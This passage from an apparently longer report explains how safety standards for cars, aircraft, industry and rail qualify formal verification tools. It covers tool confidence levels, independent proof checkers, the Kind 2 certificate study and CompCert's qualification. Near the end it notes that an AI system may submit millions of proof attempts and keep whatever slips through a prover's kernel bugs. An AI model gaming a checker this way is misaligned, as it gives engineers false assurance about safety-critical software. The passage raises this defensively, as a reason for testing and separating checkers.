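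Every such chain ends with something that people accept without a machine-checked proof. They can read the rules of the logic and the final theorem, run test programs to compare the processor description with real chips, and repeat the last check on different hardware. They trust the logic to be consistent because of its relationship to set theory, in which mathematicians have worked for about a century without finding a contradiction. Kang and Kim point out that this is a better assumption than the one it replaces. The safety of each new program is a new claim with little evidence behind it, whereas every proof in the same logic relies on the same assumption of consistency.

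## What do safety standards require of a verification tool?

Safety standards require a company to work out what would happen if a verification tool were wrong and whether anyone would notice. The answers determine how much evidence the company must collect about the tool, but the standards do not require a proof that it is correct. This procedure, called tool qualification, leads to a judgement about one tool in one project, such as TÜV's acceptance of Isabelle for the SAMS software.

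| Industry | Rules for tools | Edition |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | ISO 26262, part 8 | 2018 |
| Aircraft | DO-178C, with DO-330 on tools and DO-333 on formal methods | 2011 |
| Industry in general | IEC 61508 | 2010 |
| Rail | EN 50716, which replaced EN 50128 | 2023 |

Committees have been preparing third editions of ISO 26262 and IEC 61508. exida's *PC-lint Plus C/C++ Static Analysis Tool* (2026), a tool certificate from July 2026, still refers to the 2010 edition of IEC 61508.

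### Tool confidence in ISO 26262

Under ISO 26262, engineers classify each use of a tool in two ways, which Bagnara (2021), in *The Qualification of Software Tools in Safety-Related Development*, summarises. The first is tool impact. A use is TI1 if the tool can neither introduce an error into the product nor fail to detect one, and TI2 otherwise. The second is tool error detection, the confidence that something in the development process will prevent or catch the tool's mistakes. TD1 means high confidence, TD2 medium, and TD3 low or unknown. Together they give the tool confidence level:

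| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification, and a tool at TCL3 needs the most. The name causes confusion. Bagnara describes TCL3 as a need for high confidence in the tool, while Validas' *What Is the Tool Confidence Level?* describes it as low confidence. The obligations are the same under both descriptions.

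ISO 26262 offers four ways to qualify a tool. For a tool at TCL3, used on software in the two strictest grades, C and D, it rates them as follows:

| Method | Rating |
|---|---|
| Confidence from earlier use | Recommended |
| Evaluation of how the developers built the tool | Recommended |
| Validation, mainly by testing the tool | Highly recommended |
| Development of the tool under a safety standard | Highly recommended |

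Validation must use the project's actual configuration and computer environment. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) describes qualifying a verification tool with a set of tests. It argues that a subset of the possible cases was enough because the aim was to show that the tool was accurate, not to cover everything.

Adding checks to the development process can be cheaper than qualifying tools, because more tools then reach TCL1. In *ISO 26262*, Slotosch, Wildmoser and colleagues analysed 37 tools used to write automotive software. Eleven would have needed qualification, but only one did after the engineers added simple checks, such as inspecting a log of compiler calls. Most of the researchers worked for Validas, which developed software for this kind of analysis. The researchers also recommend using a second, independently developed tool as a check,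 but warn that two tools may contain the same bought-in component and fail together.

### A prover with and without a second checker

Suppose a carmaker uses a proof assistant to show that a brake command always stays within range, and drops the tests that would have checked this. The classification that follows is the writer's own, and neither ISO nor an assessor has published it.

A bug in the prover could hide a defect in the brakes, so the prover's impact is rated TI2. If nothing else checks the proof, nobody can tell when the prover has wrongly reported success, and its error detection is rated TD3. Together, these ratings put the prover at TCL3. For a TCL3 tool used at grade D, which usually applies to brakes, the carmaker should validate the prover by testing or choose one developed under a safety standard.

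Now suppose that the carmaker also exports each proof to an independent checker. Slotosch and colleagues list the possible errors of a tool separately and let the worst one decide its level. For a prover, the list might look like this:

| Possible error | Prover alone | With an independent checker |
|---|---|---|
| The kernel accepts an invalid proof that a person wrote in good faith | TCL3 | TCL1 |
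| The kernel accepts an invalid proof from a search that keeps whatever passes | TCL3 | TCL2 |
| The translator from C into logic misrepresents the program | TCL3 | TCL3 |
| The prover crashes or runs out of time | TCL1 | TCL1 |

The first row is TCL1 because an honest mistake would have to trigger a bug in both programs to go undetected. The second row is less favourable because, in the summer of 2026, nanoda missed two of the five Lean kernel bugs that an exported proof could still exploit. One could argue for TCL3 in that row too if the proof's author might be attacking both checkers. In the third row, the second checker makes no difference because it receives the same wrong formulas as the first.

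The carmaker therefore gains little unless it treats the translator as a separate tool and checks it another way, such as by testing the compiled program.

The independent checker also has tool impact TI2. Its mistakes matter only if the prover has already accepted a bad proof. The carmaker could therefore argue that neither program needs qualification because each protects against the other's errors, but this argument holds only if the two are independent. It would be safer to qualify the checker, which is the smaller program.

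### Aircraft: DO-178C and DO-330

DO-178C assigns airborne software to one of five levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. A tool needs qualification if it replaces, reduces or automates a required activity and nobody verifies its output. The required level depends on which of three criteria applies:

1. The tool's output becomes part of the airborne software, so the tool could insert an error. Compilers and code generators are examples.
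2. The tool could only fail to detect an error, but the company also uses its results to justify dropping some other activity.
3. The tool could only fail to detect an error, and the company uses its results for nothing else.

DO-330 has five tool qualification levels, of which TQL-1 is the strictest:

| Criterion | Software level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (could insert an error) | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
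| 2 (could miss an error, and replaces other work) | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| 3 (could only miss an error) | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A prover normally falls under criterion 3. It moves to criterion 2 if, for example, the company uses a proof about the source code to justify dropping certain tests.

The levels differ greatly in how much work they require. At TQL-5, the user writes down what the tool should do and runs test cases to show that it does so. From TQL-4 upwards, the tool's developers must also provide evidence about how they built it, and the objectives are essentially those for the airborne software itself, according to Cofer (2015) in *Are You Qualified For This Position?*. A company can therefore use a prover on the most critical flight software after doing little more than testing the prover. Cofer, who worked at the avionics company Rockwell Collins, told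 researchers that the requirements for verification tools were less demanding than they thought.

DO-333 also requires the method to be sound, meaning that it never asserts that a property is true when it may not be. Declaring a program correct after testing a sample of inputs would fail this requirement. Rizaldi's distance checker uses a method that would meet it, calculating with intervals that always contain the true value. Companies typically cite peer-reviewed papers as evidence that a method is sound.

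DO-333's soundness requirement applies to the method, not to the program that carries it out. The Lean bug behind the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, for example, was a mistake in the program, so it would not have affected an argument that Lean's logic is sound. DO-333 leaves such mistakes to tool qualification. Cofer argues that a higher bar would discourage companies from using formal tools at all. That is a fair point, because a company without a prover would have to rely on tests and reviews, which can miss far more. But the strict requirement then covers only the method, which is the part of a prover that has caused the least trouble.

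### Two tools instead of one

Companies often ask whether they can avoid qualification by using two different tools. Pothon (2015), a certification consultant, concluded in *Dissimilar tools* that they mostly can't. He gives no credit for a pair of tools if neither has evidence behind it, because "n x 0 = 0 for any n". At least one tool must be qualified at TQL-5. Using two tools mainly helps under criterion 2 at software levels A and B, where two different tools at TQL-5 might replace one at TQL-4. This would help a company that can't get development records from the tool's supplier.

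These are Pothon's own views. An aviation forum discussed the question and could not agree on guidance, so each company has to negotiate with its certification authority. He also reports that some projects had two unqualified tools accepted for simple tasks, such as comparing files.

Two tools count as different only if the company has taken steps to prevent them from making the same error. Pothon would rule out shared libraries, and possibly a shared programming language. By that standard, lean4lean would hardly count as different from Lean's official kernel, because it copies part of the kernel's design and uses Lean's runtime. Nanoda comes closer to meeting the standard, but it has accepted the same false proof as the official kernel, so a company would also need to compare how the two programs handle the difficult parts of the logic.

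### Kind 2: qualifying the checker instead

If a qualified tool verifies another tool's output, the other tool does not need to be qualified. A company could therefore let a large, unqualified prover write certificates and qualify only the small program that checks them. Between 2014 and 2016, Rockwell Collins and the University of Iowa tried this for NASA with Kind 2, a model checker. A model checker tries to prove that a design has some property in every state it can reach, for example that an autopilot always has exactly one mode active.

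Mebsout and Tinelli, in *Proof Certificates for SMT-based Model Checkers for Infinite-state Systems*, explain how the certificates work. Kind 2 may use several search methods at once, but every successful search ends with the same two items: an invariant, φ, and a number, k. Three facts then establish the property:

1. φ holds in the first k steps of any run.
2. If φ has held for k steps in a row, it also holds in the next.
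3. φ implies the property.

With k = 1, this is the ordinary induction used for the brake controller in the first section. The SMT solver CVC4 proves the three facts and writes out its proofs, which a small checker then examines. The checker has 5,300 lines of C++, plus 444 lines that define the proof rules.

The translation from the engineer's design into logic could also be wrong. Kind 2 therefore compares its translation with JKind's, a model checker that a different team wrote in a different language. Kind 2 proves that the two translations always agree on whether the property holds, and produces a certificate for this too. A mistake common to both translators would still go unnoticed.

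Mebsout and Tinelli tested the method on problems that Kind 2 could solve within five minutes. They produced and checked a proof of the property for about 80% of them, and a complete proof that included the translation for about 60%. The whole process took less than ten times as long as just solving the problem. Most failures occurred because CVC4 could not yet write a full proof. CVC4 could also fill a gap in a proof with a placeholder rule that proves any formula. Mebsout and Tinelli described the placeholder as temporary, but a certificate that contains it gives no assurance, so a company would have to reject it.

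*Formal Methods Tool Qualification* (Wagner, Cofer and colleagues, 2017) reports on the whole project, which considered both qualifying Kind 2 itself and qualifying the certificate checker instead. NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* describes the work as a simulated qualification. The work gives companies and authorities a worked example but not a precedent, because no authority had to accept the result for a real aircraft.

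How much work this saves depends on the qualification level. At TQL-5, a company has to test the tool it qualifies against that tool's stated requirements, and the checker's requirements are simpler than Kind 2's. At TQL-4, it also needs evidence of how the tool was developed, which would be much easier to produce for a checker of a few thousand lines than for a model checker and an SMT solver. The checker also changes less often than Kind 2. A new search method in Kind 2 can produce the same kind of certificate, so the checker would not need to be requalified.

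### Industry and rail

IEC 61508 sorts tools into three classes by what their output can affect:

| Class | Effect of a tool error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | None on the running program | Text editor |
| T2 | The tool may miss a defect, but can't create one | Test tool, proof checker |
| T3 | The tool may put a defect into the running program | Compiler |

For classes T2 and T3, a company must assess how far it relies on the tool and how the tool could fail. For T3, it also needs evidence that the tool does what its specification or manual describes. The same proof assistant can fall into either class, depending on how it is used. Isabelle is a T2 tool when it checks a proof about existing C code, as in SAMS, but a T3 tool when it generates the program, as it did for the safe-distance checker.

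Slotosch and colleagues point out that IEC 61508 classifies each tool in isolation. A later check can remove the need for qualification under ISO 26262, but it can't do so for a T3 tool under IEC 61508.

EN 50716 uses the same three classes for railway software. Many certificates still refer to its predecessor, EN 50128. For instance, CodeSecure's *CodeSonar Static Analysis Tool* (2023) certifies a program that looks for defects in source code as a T2 tool for safety integrity level 4, the highest.

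Bagnara calls talk of "certified tools" a marketing hoax, because a tool can be qualified only for a particular use and the user remains responsible for it. He is the chief technology officer of a company that sells a competing tool, but the certificates support his point that qualification is limited to particular uses. CodeSecure's certificate applies only under the conditions in the product's manuals, and exida's contains a similar restriction.

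### CompCert in a power station and an aircraft

The verified compiler CompCert has passed qualification in real projects. MTU Friedrichshafen makes diesel engines for the emergency generators of nuclear power stations. Kästner, Barrho and colleagues (2018) describe in *CompCert* how the compiler replaced an ordinary one for building the engines' control software. New bugs kept turning up in the old compiler, and each one had to be evaluated. Once the supplier stopped supporting a version, MTU had to either pay the supplier to check whether later bugs affected that version or qualify a newer one.

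CompCert's proof does not cover every step from source code to running program, so MTU combined it with other evidence:

| Step | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| Preparing the source text, with GCC | Tests, and coding rules that allow only simple constructs |
| Parts of CompCert's parsing | Tests |
| Translation and optimisation, with CompCert | Machine-checked proof |
| Assembling and linking, with GCC | A separate program, Valex, compares the result with CompCert's output |

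The proof also assumes that the source program has no undefined behaviour, such as division by zero. MTU used another tool, Astrée, to show this, and also qualified both Astrée and Valex. The tests therefore target the unverified code, where Yang and colleagues found CompCert's bugs. MTU could also switch on optimisations it had previously avoided as too risky, which reduced the worst-case processor load by about 28%.

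According to AbsInt's *Formally verified compilation*, CompCert was qualified in 2017 under IEC 61508 and the nuclear standard IEC 60880. AbsInt sells CompCert, and several of its employees co-wrote the account by Kästner and colleagues.

Qualification took longer for aircraft. In 2015, Cofer thought that a qualified compiler "does not buy you much" in aviation, and that tools at TQL-1 to TQL-4 were still difficult to qualify. In March 2026, CompCert's developers announced that it had been qualified for a computer in ATR 42 and 72 regional aircraft, which they called "a huge effort". For the first time, makers of critical avionics software could claim credit under DO-178C for using a compiler. According to AbsInt's announcement, published in Aerospace Innovations' *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* (2026), proofs about the source code can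 now replace some tests of the compiled program.

These projects also rely on Rocq, which checked CompCert's proof. Since 2019, users have been able to recheck the whole proof with coqchk, a separate program. CompCert 3.17, released in February 2026, added support for Rocq 9.1, which still had the faulty termination check that Rocq's developers fixed a month later in version 9.2.0. Nothing suggests that CompCert's proof depends on this bug, and rerunning the proof on a fixed version would show whether it does.

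### Where the rules fit provers badly

The standards were written with accidental errors in mind. Tests are a reasonable way to look for bugs that ordinary use might trigger, such as Rocq's confusion of values in types with more than 256 alternatives, but they are poor at finding bugs that only specially constructed input triggers, like most of those in Lean in 2026. A kernel could have passed thorough validation in June and still accepted the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture in July.

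Confidence from earlier use has a similar weakness. It is based on users who wrote proofs in good faith, so it is little guide to how reliable the prover will be when an AI system submits millions of attempts and keeps whatever passes. A company that uses such a system should record this as part of the tool's intended use, because it changes which errors are likely. The company should also test the prover with false statements and known exploits, and run the checker separately from the AI system.

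The other difficulty is that qualification applies to only one version of a tool. Under DO-330, according to *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of the program verifier of that name, developers must use exactly the version that their company qualified, and each release that changes what the tool can do may need qualification again. A company that qualified Lean's kernel at the beginning of July 2026 would have faced four releases with new soundness fixes by mid-September. It would have had to either keep using a version with publicly known exploits or upgrade each time and repeat the paperwork four times in eight weeks.

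Separating the prover from the checker, as in the Kind 2 study, makes requalification easier. Engineers can change the prover freely, and the company has to requalify only the checker. But checkers need repairs too, as nanoda did in July 2026, so the company should automate its checker tests and expect to run them often.

### What to do when someone reports a soundness bug

A company can prepare by storing each exported proof together with the exact specification, the version of the program that the proof is about, the list of permitted axioms, and the versions of the tools. When someone announces a soundness bug, the company can then proceed as follows:

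1. Find out which versions have the bug, and treat every proof that only those versions have checked as unconfirmed. Searching the proofs for the faulty feature can help to set priorities, but a proof may use it indirectly.
2. If no repair is available yet, recheck the proofs with a different checker that rejects the published exploit, as the latest version of nanoda did after the Collatz disproof.
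3. When the repair arrives, add the exploit to the validation tests and qualify the repaired checker.
4. Recheck all the stored proofs with it, and record the results with the product's safety evidence.

The checking itself is cheap, even for a library as large as Mathlib. Most of the cost lies in the qualification and the records.

A proof may fail for a harmless reason, such as a change in the file format or a stricter rule that also excludes some valid proofs. Until engineers confirm that the cause is harmless or find a new proof, they should treat the requirement as unverified and rely on other evidence, such as the tests that the proof had replaced. If the software is already in vehicles, the manufacturer must also decide whether that evidence is strong enough to keep the vehicles on the road.
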